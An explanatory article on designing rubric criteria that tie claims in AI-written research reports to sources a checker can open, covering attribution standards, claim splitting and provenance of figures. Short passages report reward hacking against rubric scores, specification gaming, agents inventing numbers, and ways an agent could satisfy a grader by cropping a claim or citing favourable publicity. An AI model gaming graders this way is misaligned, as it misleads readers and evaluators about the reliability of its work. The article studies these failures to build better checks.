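# Rubric criteria that tie each claim in a report to a source a checker can open

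## What it means to trace a claim to its source

A traceability criterion is an item in a grading rubric that passes a claim only if it cites evidence that a checker can open and that supports the claim. Researchers and companies use such criteria mostly to grade reports written by AI agents. Such a report can contain a hundred citations, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which of them support the claims they are attached to.

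A rubric is a list of requirements for judging a piece of work, such as a school essay. Each requirement that gets its own score is a rubric criterion. Many AI papers call a single criterion "a rubric", so a test set with "4,014 rubrics" has 4,014 criteria. The work being judged is the deliverable, which here is usually a report that somebody will accept or reject. The grader is whoever applies the rubric. It may be a person, but when there are thousands of verdicts to give, it is more often an LLM judge, a large language model that receives the task, the deliverable and a criterion, and returns a verdict.

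*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 101 research tasks with 2,593 criteria, all of which people wrote and reviewed. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and +5. Criteria with weights of 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory, and faults such as factual errors have negative weights. The judge gives each criterion 1 if it is satisfied, 0.5 if it is partly satisfied and 0 if it is not satisfied. The score is the weighted sum of these verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a report that satisfies a criterion weighted 5, partly satisfies one weighted 3 and commits a fault weighted −2 scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / 8, or about 56%.

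Citations make up a small part of such a rubric, so a report can lose every citation point and still get a respectable total. One of the six categories of criteria in Sharma and colleagues' rubric, "Use of References", covers whether references are specific, relevant and supportive of the claims. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, experts wrote roughly 20 criteria per task across seven dimensions, with "evidence and citation quality" separate from "factual accuracy".

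The reports come from deep research agents. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), these agents all plan searches, retrieve and read sources, and update what they know, repeating these steps until they can write up the result. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised that its tool would produce a report at the level of a research analyst in 5 to 30 minutes and could "cite each claim". It also warned that the tool might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs of claim and cited source in 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. The averages ran from 25 pairs for Perplexity to 117 for Qwen, with OpenAI at 109. If each pair took three minutes to check, a person would need more than five hours for an average OpenAI report. For this reason, Rasheed, Banerjee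 and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the real burden on a careful reader is tracing, which means working out which passage supports which sentence and what the agent ignored.

Rubrics are supposed to take over part of that work, but an agent, or a developer who tunes one, works towards the score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, and Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm.

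A rubric is a specification, and a model can learn to satisfy it without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a language model's answers before and after training on rubric scores. Strong LLM judges given the rubric preferred the answers from after training, while strong judges without it preferred the earlier ones.

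### Three criteria and one sentence

Suppose an agent writes a report on a hospital programme that aims to keep discharged patients from having to come back. The report contains this sentence, with a link to a study at the end:

> The programme cut readmissions by 18% and is now used in 40 hospitals.

The relevant sentence in the study reads:

> Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65; there was no significant change overall.

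Both sentences are invented. What a grader makes of the first depends heavily on how the criterion is worded.

The criterion "the report cites sources" requires only one working link anywhere in the report, so the grader can decide at a glance. The agent could cite a dictionary for the meaning of "readmission", leave the 18% figure without a reference, and still pass. A reading list at the end would also pass, even if the agent never opened the items on it.

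"Each claim has a citation" is stricter, since it forces the agent to attach a source to the 18%. The hospital sentence still passes because it ends in a link. A grader checking sentence by sentence will probably not notice that the link has to support two claims, one about readmissions and one about the number of hospitals. An agent could even cite the same study after every sentence in the report. Software can easily enforce a rule like this, and some systems do something close to it. The research agent's reports in *MIRA* (2026) must pass an automatic gate, which checks that the references are reachable and that there are as many as the task requires. *MIRA* states that the gate does not test whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. For the paper's sample reports, the team reopened the sources of specific claims and marked the claims that were missing from the page or only partly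 on it.

If the criterion is "each claim points to a passage that supports it", the grader has to open the study and read it, and the hospital sentence now fails. The passage doesn't mention 40 hospitals. The 18% applies only to patients under 65, while most readers would take it as the overall change, which the study found was not significant. "Cut" also implies that the programme caused the drop, but the study reports only that readmissions fell.

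A hurried grader can still accept the sentence because "readmissions" and "18%" appear in both the report and the source. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a grader had credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion had two parts and the grader credited it when only one was met. In another fifth, the grader had matched the broad topic instead of the precise claim. Those criteria concerned the content of medical and scientific answers, so the proportions may be quite different for citations, but a grader could easily make either mistake with the hospital sentence.

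An agent can also get past a careful grader. It could write only "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65", which the passage supports word for word, and leave out the more important half of the result. Or it could look for a source more favourable to its claim. If the company that sells the programme has put out a press release containing the report's sentence, the agent can cite that release, which fully supports the claim.

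### Existence, topic, support and truth

The press release shows that a good citation doesn't make a claim true. A checker needs to test four properties separately, and the hospital sentence could fail any of them.

| Property | Question for the checker | How the hospital sentence could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the reference lead to a real document? | The agent made up the study |
| Topic | Does the document deal with the subject of the claim? | The link opens a real study of nurse staffing |
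| Support | Is the passage enough to establish the whole claim? | The passage covers only patients under 65 and no hospital count |
| Truth | Are things in fact as the claim describes them? | The press release repeats the claim, but readmissions never changed |

Whether a source exists is the easiest thing to check and, with current models, probably the least informative. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that nearly all the models' references were real, except that one model tended to invent clinical-trial numbers. But only 37% of 4,649 real references fully supported the claim beside them.

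Retrieval systems can return sources that match a claim's topic without supporting the claim. Rasheed and colleagues point out that many of these systems turn texts into lists of numbers and fetch the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" therefore returns papers that mention X and Y, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or deal with something else. Any of these can look right to the agent. Graders can also confuse relevance with support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* is a 2026 benchmark in which LLM judges answer two yes-or-no questions about whether the source is relevant to the text and whether it supports the facts. The relevance question also mentioned "supporting information", so judges disagreed about whether sources on the right subject with the wrong facts were relevant. This overlap between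 the questions was the most frequent reason for disagreement about relevance.

A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. If a report says that a programme runs in 40 hospitals and cites a study that doesn't show this, the claim fails a traceability criterion even though it may be true. This can seem harsh to someone whose report is correct, but the grader is judging what a reader could confirm from the evidence provided.

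### The attribution standard and the first systems that cited evidence

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021), gives the usual definition of support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Let *s* be a statement that a reader can understand on its own, interpreted as of the time it is made, and let *P* be the passages that the system offers as its source. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a level of confidence the evaluators choose, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

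A claim's meaning depends on its time and context. "Is now used in 40 hospitals" describes the moment of writing, so a page from five years ago cannot verify it. "He was 25 years old" means little until the reader knows who and when, so the test applies to the full meaning, which here is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, passes even if the number 25 appears nowhere in it, because the standard allows simple inference.

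Rashkin and colleagues tested whether people could apply this by training nine annotators and having five of them judge each example. The annotators first saw the text without the source and decided whether they could understand it, since the team had found that people forgive vague wording once the source has filled in the gaps. Then they saw the source and answered whether it supported all of the information in the text. A text failed if any part was unsupported, if its wording was misleading, or if it lost important context. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of these ratings of support, depending on the task.

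Under these instructions, the hospital sentence clearly fails. The cropped version, "According to the study, readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65," is harder to judge. It passes the bare test, but an annotator could reject it for omitting the overall result. That depends on what the annotator considers important and on the overall result being in the same passage. If the contrary finding were in another paper, nobody applying the test would see it.

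The standard deliberately does not measure whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. On a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, only 15.6% of the replies written by people passed, compared with 92.4% of those from a model trained to stick to the source. The annotators compared each reply with a single sentence from Wikipedia, and people may well have drawn on something else, so the low pass rate does not mean that they were mostly wrong.

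In the same month, OpenAI published a system whose training depended on checking whether sources supported its answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to search the web and scroll through pages as text. When the model used its quote command, the software saved the extract with the page title and domain name, and the model later composed its answer from these extracts. Human labellers then compared pairs of answers with the references beside them. The team's argument for this set-up still underlies most traceability criteria. Judging whether an arbitrary claim is true can take expertise and independent research, whereas judging whether a set of sources supports it is much easier to do and easier to set out as an unambiguous procedure.

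Nakano and colleagues noted that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that labellers will find convincing, even when those references give an unfair picture of the evidence. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, so users may rely on those answers too much. When asked whether making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, which the paper presents as an example of quoting from an unreliable source. A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, which backed its answers with verbatim quotations.

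These systems answered single questions, usually in a paragraph or less. The products of 2025 and 2026 write whole reports, so grading has had to cover many claims at once. DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 100 expert-designed tasks, scores a report's quality and its citations separately. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first score as a comparison with a reference report on points such as comprehensiveness and readability. The second score, called FACT, comes from an automatic check of whether the cited sources support the claims. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) cautions that FACT does not by itself establish a source's authority or the truth of every claim.

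Keeping the two scores separate was sensible because one is a poor predictor of the other. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a report can score well on quality while individual citations remain impossible to verify. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, broke agents' reports into claims and compared them with the evidence the agents had retrieved. Even strong systems attributed claims to the wrong sources and left out key evidence, and their rubric scores could stay stable despite these errors.

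## Writing a criterion that demands traceable evidence

A grader will miss citation errors like these unless the rubric requires a check for them, and many rubrics ask for evidence in a single sentence. Sharma and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a task on whether social media has done society more harm than good. One criterion, with a weight of −4, applies if the report "contains blanket statements especially regarding mental health impacts" without citations. In the paper's example of how experts improve a rubric, the first draft says only that the report "just says things are bad for people's feelings without any proof". The final version lists the statements to look for, such as those about anxiety or sleep, but it doesn't define a good citation, so a report could avoid the penalty with any link. Only 3.5% of the benchmark's criteria are about references, which is fewer than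 one per task.

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants mark reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria. A report can get a 3 for "Data Integrity" only if every quantitative and sourced claim is verifiable. The criterion covers all of these claims, but the consultant has to give a single mark for dozens of them. A second expert then checks whether each cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the task allowed the agent to use it.

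Prompts for LLM judges tend to be more exact. The citation verifier in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, must split a claim into its factual parts and check each against the supplied sources. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), the judge may call a claim supported only if the results establish it "at the strength and scope the authors state". If they establish only a weaker or narrower version, the judge labels the claim "overstated". The grading prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) includes a reminder that web addresses in a report do not prove its facts.

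Someone writing a criterion has to decide which claims need evidence, what counts as evidence, how precisely the report must cite it, how fully it must support each claim, and how heavily to penalize an uncited claim.

### Which claims need evidence

Few people want a footnote on every sentence. *Traceable Scholarship* (Jing, 2026), a proposal for humanities research done with AI, divides claims into three types and sets different requirements for each.

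A source-dependent claim reports what a source contains, for example that Kant divides humankind into several races in a particular text. Jing wants such a claim to be traceable to the original text, the edition and a stable locator, and wants readers to be able to tell quotation from paraphrase. Both halves of the hospital sentence are source-dependent claims.

An interpretation that combines sources needs more than a single supporting passage. Jing gives the example of a tension between Kant's universal history and his racial classification, which a reader can't confirm from any one page. The author should supply the passages, explain the inference that joins them, and say how strong the evidence is and where counter-examples limit it. Suppose the hospital report concludes from three studies that such programmes help younger patients more than older ones. A grader should ask for a passage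 from each study, a sentence on how they fit together, and any study that found the reverse. If the criterion demanded one passage stating the conclusion, the agent would score better by finding a source that already stated it than by comparing the studies itself.

Normative and theoretical claims, such as "hospitals should adopt the programme", rest on argument. For these, Jing asks for public reasoning, relevant scholarship and room for others to refute the claim, but doesn't require a source page that states it. If the report adds "because it cuts readmissions", that reason is a factual claim, and the grader should still check it.

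Exemptions like this need care. *DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2025), a benchmark for expert reports, sorts claims into six types and checks three of them against sources: claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a citation earlier in the paragraph, and claims that rely on one in a previous paragraph. The other three types cover structural, internal and otherwise unverifiable claims. One of the paper's examples of an exempt claim is that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. This is an ordinary factual claim, but it is not checked against a source because the agent didn't cite one anywhere in the report.

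It is safer to decide whether a claim needs a citation from its content. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses rubric scores to train research agents, the judge checks whether each uncited claim needs a citation. A factual statement that needs one gets 0 for citation recall, while a transition, summary or reasoning step gets 1.

### Locators, strictness and penalties

If a report only links to a 60-page PDF, the checker has to search for the passage that supports the claim. Jing asks for a page, volume, archive number or time code together with the relevant fragment of text. Page 192 of a PDF may be page 170 of the printed book, so the criterion should specify which page number to cite. For a web page without page numbers, an exact quotation and the date of access serve much the same purpose.

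The criterion should also specify how close the citation must be to the claim. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which grades AI-written literature reviews, accepts a source cited within a few sentences of the claim. This spares the writer from repeating citations, but a wide range also lets the grader count a source as support for a claim when the writer cited it for something else.

The score depends on how much of a sentence its sources must support. *DeepScholar-Bench* counts a citation as precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, but counts the sentence as covered only if its sources support every claim. Suppose a report says "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65, and 40 hospitals use the programme" and cites a source that supports only the first claim. The citation is precise, but the sentence is not covered.

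Fan and colleagues score each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They report both the average score and the share of pairs with full support. A report with six fully supported and four partly supported claims averages 0.6, and so does one with eight fully supported and two unsupported claims. But the share with full support is 60% for the first report and 80% for the second, so anyone who reads only that share will prefer the report with two unsupported claims. A grader should therefore record partial and absent support separately, even if both fail the criterion.

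A strict criterion should also let the agent attach several quotations to one claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of clinical answers, the quotations Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The figure rose to 85.1% when a judge added missing evidence from sections the model had already read.

LLM judges agree less with people when a rubric allows partial credit. Sharma and colleagues measured this agreement with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. It was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. But using two verdicts can let a partial fault go unpenalized. In the paper's example, a report that partly commits the fault of making blanket statements without citations loses 2 points under three verdicts and nothing under two, because "partly" becomes "no". Phrasing the criterion positively,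 as something the report must do, avoids this.

Another choice is whether graders may use what they already know. Menick and colleagues told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Under the *Dr.Credit* prompt, the judge may not use outside knowledge or consider the source's authority. The first rule catches some false claims that their sources support, but the verdict then depends on who is grading. I would rather keep outside knowledge out of a traceability criterion and test truth with a separate one.

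An uncited claim can lose a report a few points, as in Sharma and colleagues' rubric, or get it rejected. Asthana and colleagues reject a report if it gets 0 on any of their five criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 22 zeros for Data Integrity alone across 70 tasks. A rule this severe suits claims that a decision depends on, because one grading mistake can also get a good report rejected. The penalty for an uncited factual claim should be at least as large as for a badly cited one. Otherwise, the agent can raise its score by deleting its weakest citations.

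### A sample criterion for the hospital report

With these decisions made, a criterion for the hospital report could read:

> Every factual claim about the programme's results or use, including numbers, comparisons, causes, counts and facts inside recommendations, must come with one or more exact quotations or table cells, each with the document's title, date, and page or section. Headings, value judgements and summaries of claims supported elsewhere in the report are exempt. Publicity from the programme's seller is evidence only of what the seller says. A claim passes only if the evidence establishes all of it, including the size of the change, the patients and period it applies to, any causal wording, and the date of any count. The checker may do simple arithmetic but may not use outside knowledge. Even then, a claim fails if the evidence is not at the cited location, or if the report omits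 a result from the cited page or the document's summary that would change how a reader understands the claim. The score is the share of non-exempt claims that pass, but the report is rejected if its main result fails.

Applied to several versions of the hospital sentence, it gives these verdicts:

| Claim in the report | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The programme cut readmissions by 18% | The study's sentence, with page | Fail: the figure covers only patients under 65, and the study does not show the cause |
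| Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65 | The same sentence | Fail: omits that there was no significant change overall |
| Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65, with no significant change overall | The same sentence | Pass |
| The programme cut readmissions by 18% | The seller's press release | Fail: publicity does not establish the result |
| 40 hospitals used the programme on 1 March 2026 | A health authority's register of that date, with 40 entries | Pass |
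| 40 hospitals use the programme | None | Fail, even if true |

The rule about omitted results covers only the cited page and the summary because graders can't read every source in full. The criterion also depends on someone correctly splitting the original sentence into two claims, which is a separate step.

Giving the grader a few of these rows along with the criterion would help. Sharma and colleagues found that short examples inside criteria raised agreement between judges and people by one to four points. When they had a language model expand the criteria instead, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points.

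### Numbers from datasets and from the agent's own analysis

If the agent calculates from downloaded discharge records that readmissions fell by 11%, it has no passage to quote, because nobody has published that figure before. In *Paper Pilot*, a workflow for writing scientific papers with a language model, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) separate literature evidence from artifact evidence, which is the code, data, logs and figures behind a paper's own results. They argue that a citation can support a background claim but cannot validate a new measurement unless the author links it to its data and analysis.

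The evidence record designed by Jha and colleagues has fields for the exact claim, its type, the kind of evidence and an identifier such as a file path, run number or hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Optional fields cover the code, data, software environment and random seed, and others track human approval and revisions. They fill in and check these records through prompts and human review. They say they have not yet built a machine-readable schema, a validation engine or a registry of artifacts.

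A preliminary test of the underlying rules used small invented datasets, and each task asked for some quantities that the data did not contain, such as a p-value. Without the rules, GPT-4o mini invented a number in all 60 cases and GPT-5.2 in 22 of 30. When the prompt required a placeholder for missing evidence, GPT-4o mini invented a number in 16 of 60 cases and GPT-5.2 in none of 30. A criterion can encourage the same behaviour by deducting points for an unsupported figure but not for saying that the figure is unavailable.

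The evidence to request depends on where the number comes from:

| Evidence | What the report attaches | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage | Edition or date, page or section, exact words | Finds the passage and compares it with the claim |
| Dataset | Version or hash, query with all filters, resulting figure | Reruns the query and compares the figure, unit and scope |
| Agent's own analysis | Code version, data hash, settings, run number, log line | Confirms that the named run produced the figure, and reruns it if that is cheap |

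For datasets, a number can appear in the right file and still not answer the question. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a frozen set, identified by a hash, of 2,163 documents from US company filings. When they asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing lists 256 as the holding of one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

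Zhu and colleagues therefore check whether a number has the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope, separately from whether the agent copied or calculated it correctly. Depending on the agent, 67.5% to 81.8% of the claims that failed any check had correct digits or arithmetic but misstated what the number referred to. For the 11% figure, the report would have to state which hospitals, patients and dates it covers, how many days after discharge a return still counts as a readmission, and whether the fall is in percent or percentage points.

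The same mistake is common when agents report their own experiments. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these numbers. A criterion should therefore require each number to be traced to the run that produced it.

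*ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log. Software then compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log, and 627 of 639 matched. But the comparison allows a 5% difference, so "18%" would match a logged 17.2%, and it doesn't test whether the line describes the right experiment. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical paper, has an appendix that is closer to what a criterion should request. It names the scripts that print the paper's numbers and gives hashes for their outputs. An accompanying table maps numbers to their source fields and rounding rules.

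A failed check doesn't prove that the agent made the number up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that certified about a quarter of the claims, and people confirmed 78 of the 85 it certified. But people could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. A grader can withhold credit for an uncertified claim, but should send it to a person before calling it fabricated.

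### Claims that no short quotation can carry

Menick and colleagues give two examples of claims that a brief quotation can't support. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require going through the occupations of all the presidents, and showing that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam" would require counting the articles that do.

Demanding a quotation can push an agent towards a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported. The true answer is harder to support because hardly anyone has written that the drink doesn't make people grow wings.

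The dataset rules above can apply to statistical claims. For the foam claim, the report would name the dated copy of Wikipedia and give the method for identifying articles about plants, the query, and both counts.

Negative claims need evidence that the search was complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether any paper in any track of a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The same list of titles, none containing the phrase, can support different answers depending on what the list covers. If it is the top 20 search results, the answer is unknown. If it is the complete index of the main track, the answer is still unknown, because the paper could be in another track. Only the complete index of the whole conference justifies a "no".

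A negative answer is justified only if the evidence is complete for the scope it covers and that scope includes everything the question asks about. Min and colleagues had models fill in a certificate stating the scope of the question, the scope of the evidence, and whether the evidence was complete enough. Models from three families often treated partial evidence as complete, especially when the text only implied that it was partial. Errors most often appeared first in the description of what the evidence covered, so a grader should check that field against the source.

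For the claim "no hospital has dropped the programme", a criterion could ask for complete lists of participating hospitals at the start and end of a stated period, and a record of any that left in between. If the agent has only searched the news, it should write that its search found no hospital that had dropped the programme, and attach the queries and dates. Menick and colleagues suggest letting the claim stand if an opponent fails to produce a counter-example, though the result then depends on how hard the opponent looks.

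### Recording evidence for and against a claim

Rasheed and colleagues want agents to keep a record of the evidence against their claims as well as the evidence for them. They propose a graph that connects sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links have a strength between 0 and 1. The paper defines four measures on this graph:

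- Provenance coverage is the number of claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by the number of claims.
- Provenance soundness is the number of claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim more strongly than a chosen threshold, divided by the number of pairs.
- Contradiction transparency is the number of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by the number that exist among them.
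- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The worked example has four sources and three claims about whether looking up documents makes language models more accurate. When the agent goes straight from sources to claims, coverage is 0.33, soundness is 0.25 and transparency is 0. When it writes out its reasoning steps and labels conflicts, all three scores are 1. The example illustrates the formulas and doesn't measure how real agents perform.

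Of the four, audit effort takes the most work to measure, so Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim instead. This count could mislead, since a claim backed by a single link to a 60-page PDF would look easy to check.

Contradiction transparency has a more serious gap: it covers only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved. An agent that found only favourable studies would have no conflicts to disclose, and the formula would divide zero by zero. A rubric author who knows the subject can address this by naming the contrary evidence in a criterion, for example "the report states that readmissions did not change significantly overall". A grader can check that quickly, but it only helps with conflicts the author already knew about.

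## Splitting a report into claims that can be checked

The sample criterion scores the hospital report by the share of its claims that pass, so a grader has to know where one claim ends and the next begins. Most automatic graders use some version of this procedure:

1. Divide the report into sentences.
2. Drop the sentences with nothing to check, such as headings and advice.
3. Split the rest into atomic claims, each small enough to be supported or unsupported as a whole.
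4. Make each claim self-contained by adding whatever a reader needs to understand and check it without the surrounding text.
5. Work out which citations each claim relies on.

Suppose the report calls the programme HomeSafe, and the hospital sentence follows the remark "Hospital managers should take note". The sentence ends with two links, one to the study and one to the health authority's register of 1 March 2026, which lists 40 hospitals. The grader drops the remark, splits the sentence in two, and replaces "the programme" with its name and "now" with the date of the report. This leaves "HomeSafe cut readmissions by 18%" and "40 hospitals were using HomeSafe on 1 March 2026". Because both links come at the end of the sentence, the grader has to check each claim against both sources.

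If the grader gives one verdict on the whole sentence, the score is 0 of 1, because the study found no significant change overall. If it judges the two claims separately, the hospital count passes and the score is 1 of 2. The agent also learns which half to correct. But a grader could split the sentence further:

| Split | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Fail | 0 of 1 |
| Two claims | HomeSafe cut readmissions by 18%: fail. 40 hospitals use it: pass | 1 of 2 |
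| Five claims | Readmissions fell: fail. The fall was 18%: fail. HomeSafe caused it: fail. Hospitals use HomeSafe: pass. There are 40 of them: pass | 2 of 5 |

The report and the evidence are the same in every row, yet the score is 0%, 50% or 40%.

### FActScore and the atomic fact

Most versions of this procedure derive from a method for grading biographies. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defined a model's score as the percentage of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. An atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

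Min and colleagues' opening illustration compares two texts, one with two thirds of its facts right and the other with a tenth. A rule that fails any text with an unsupported part gives both a 0. A "partly supported" label would avoid this, but they argue that its meaning is subjective and that annotators may disagree about it.

The team asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and excluded refusals. InstructGPT first split each biography into facts, and human annotators revised the split. A different group of annotators marked each fact as irrelevant to the request, supported by English Wikipedia or not supported. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%, with irrelevant facts counted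 against them.

PerplexityAI cited a source for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation was almost no help in deciding which sentences to trust.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but research reports often don't. If every fact in the hospital report mattered equally, the number of hospitals would count as much as the effect on patients. The sample criterion therefore rejects the whole report if its main result fails.

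FActScore also looks up every fact in Wikipedia, whatever the text cites. A traceability criterion can borrow its way of splitting text, but must then match each claim with the report's own sources.

### Dropping what nobody can check

FActScore's splitter turns everything into a fact to verify, including opinions and figures of speech. This does little harm in biographies, but an explanation of plant pigments might compare betacyanin to a superhero cape, which a source can't confirm. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Under this definition, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays a single claim, although it contains three facts.

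Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, a method that extracts claims with an adapted FActScore prompt and then rewrites the vague ones. SAFE produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and split a remark that Longwood House is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four overlapping claims. Asked which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, three raters chose VeriScore's 93% of the time. However, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, so the comparison probably favors VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5.

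A strict filter can also throw away facts. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested several methods of extracting claims, including their own, Claimify, and DnD, a prompt that splits claims and adds context in one step. They used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, in which three annotators had labelled the sentences that contained a factual claim. All the methods ran on GPT-4o.

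| Method | Factual sentences kept | Other sentences wrongly kept | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.9% | 11.7% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 2.1% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 97.3% | 92.2% |

For a traceability criterion, VeriScore's error of dropping factual sentences is more serious than wrongly keeping opinions. Nobody checks a dropped sentence, and the score doesn't show that it is missing. If a grader wrongly keeps an opinion, the report loses a point, but its author can object.

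Claimify also checks a sentence for ambiguity before splitting it. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both things or only one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, Claimify rewrites the sentence to say which company did what. If readers would probably still disagree about the meaning, it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. That is sensible for a fact-checker designed to avoid false alarms, but in a rubric it would reward vague writing, so a grader should fail such a sentence or return it for rewriting.

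### How finely to split

The differences between the three splits of the hospital sentence also appear in tests on whole texts. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran FActScore on the same biographies, written by 12 language models, with six methods of splitting sentences. The score changed with the method.

The team also counted how many of each method's claims the original sentence supported, and the averages ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. The method with the highest average used examples inspired by Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which every claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. This method produced a lower FActScore than most of the others. The examples in the prompt seemed to affect the result more than the wording of the instruction did. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore use the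 same splitting model, prompt and examples for both, and report the number of claims beside the score.

Some splits also introduce errors that the grader then counts against the report. One of the six methods relied on a grammatical analysis of each sentence and turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". The original sentences supported only 86% of the claims this method produced. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against the sentence it came from and deleting those that don't follow from it. For the hospital report, this check would delete a claim that HomeSafe cut deaths if the splitter had invented it.

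Deleting bad claims doesn't restore information the splitter left out. If it turns "HomeSafe cut readmissions by 18%" into "readmissions fell by 18%", the new claim follows from the sentence, but nobody will check whether HomeSafe caused the fall. A splitter can also correct a mistake, so the checker never sees it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a false statement about Lanny Flaherty that becomes the true claim "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949", which passes. Huang scores a split on whether its claims together cover the original, whether each one follows from it, and whether they avoid overlapping. All three are needed because a splitter that returned the sentence unchanged would do well on the first two.

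The best size for a claim may depend on the judge. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged atomic facts in pairs to build claims of different sizes, then had three small language models judge them. They measured each model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, and a fine-tuned T5 model about claims with four.

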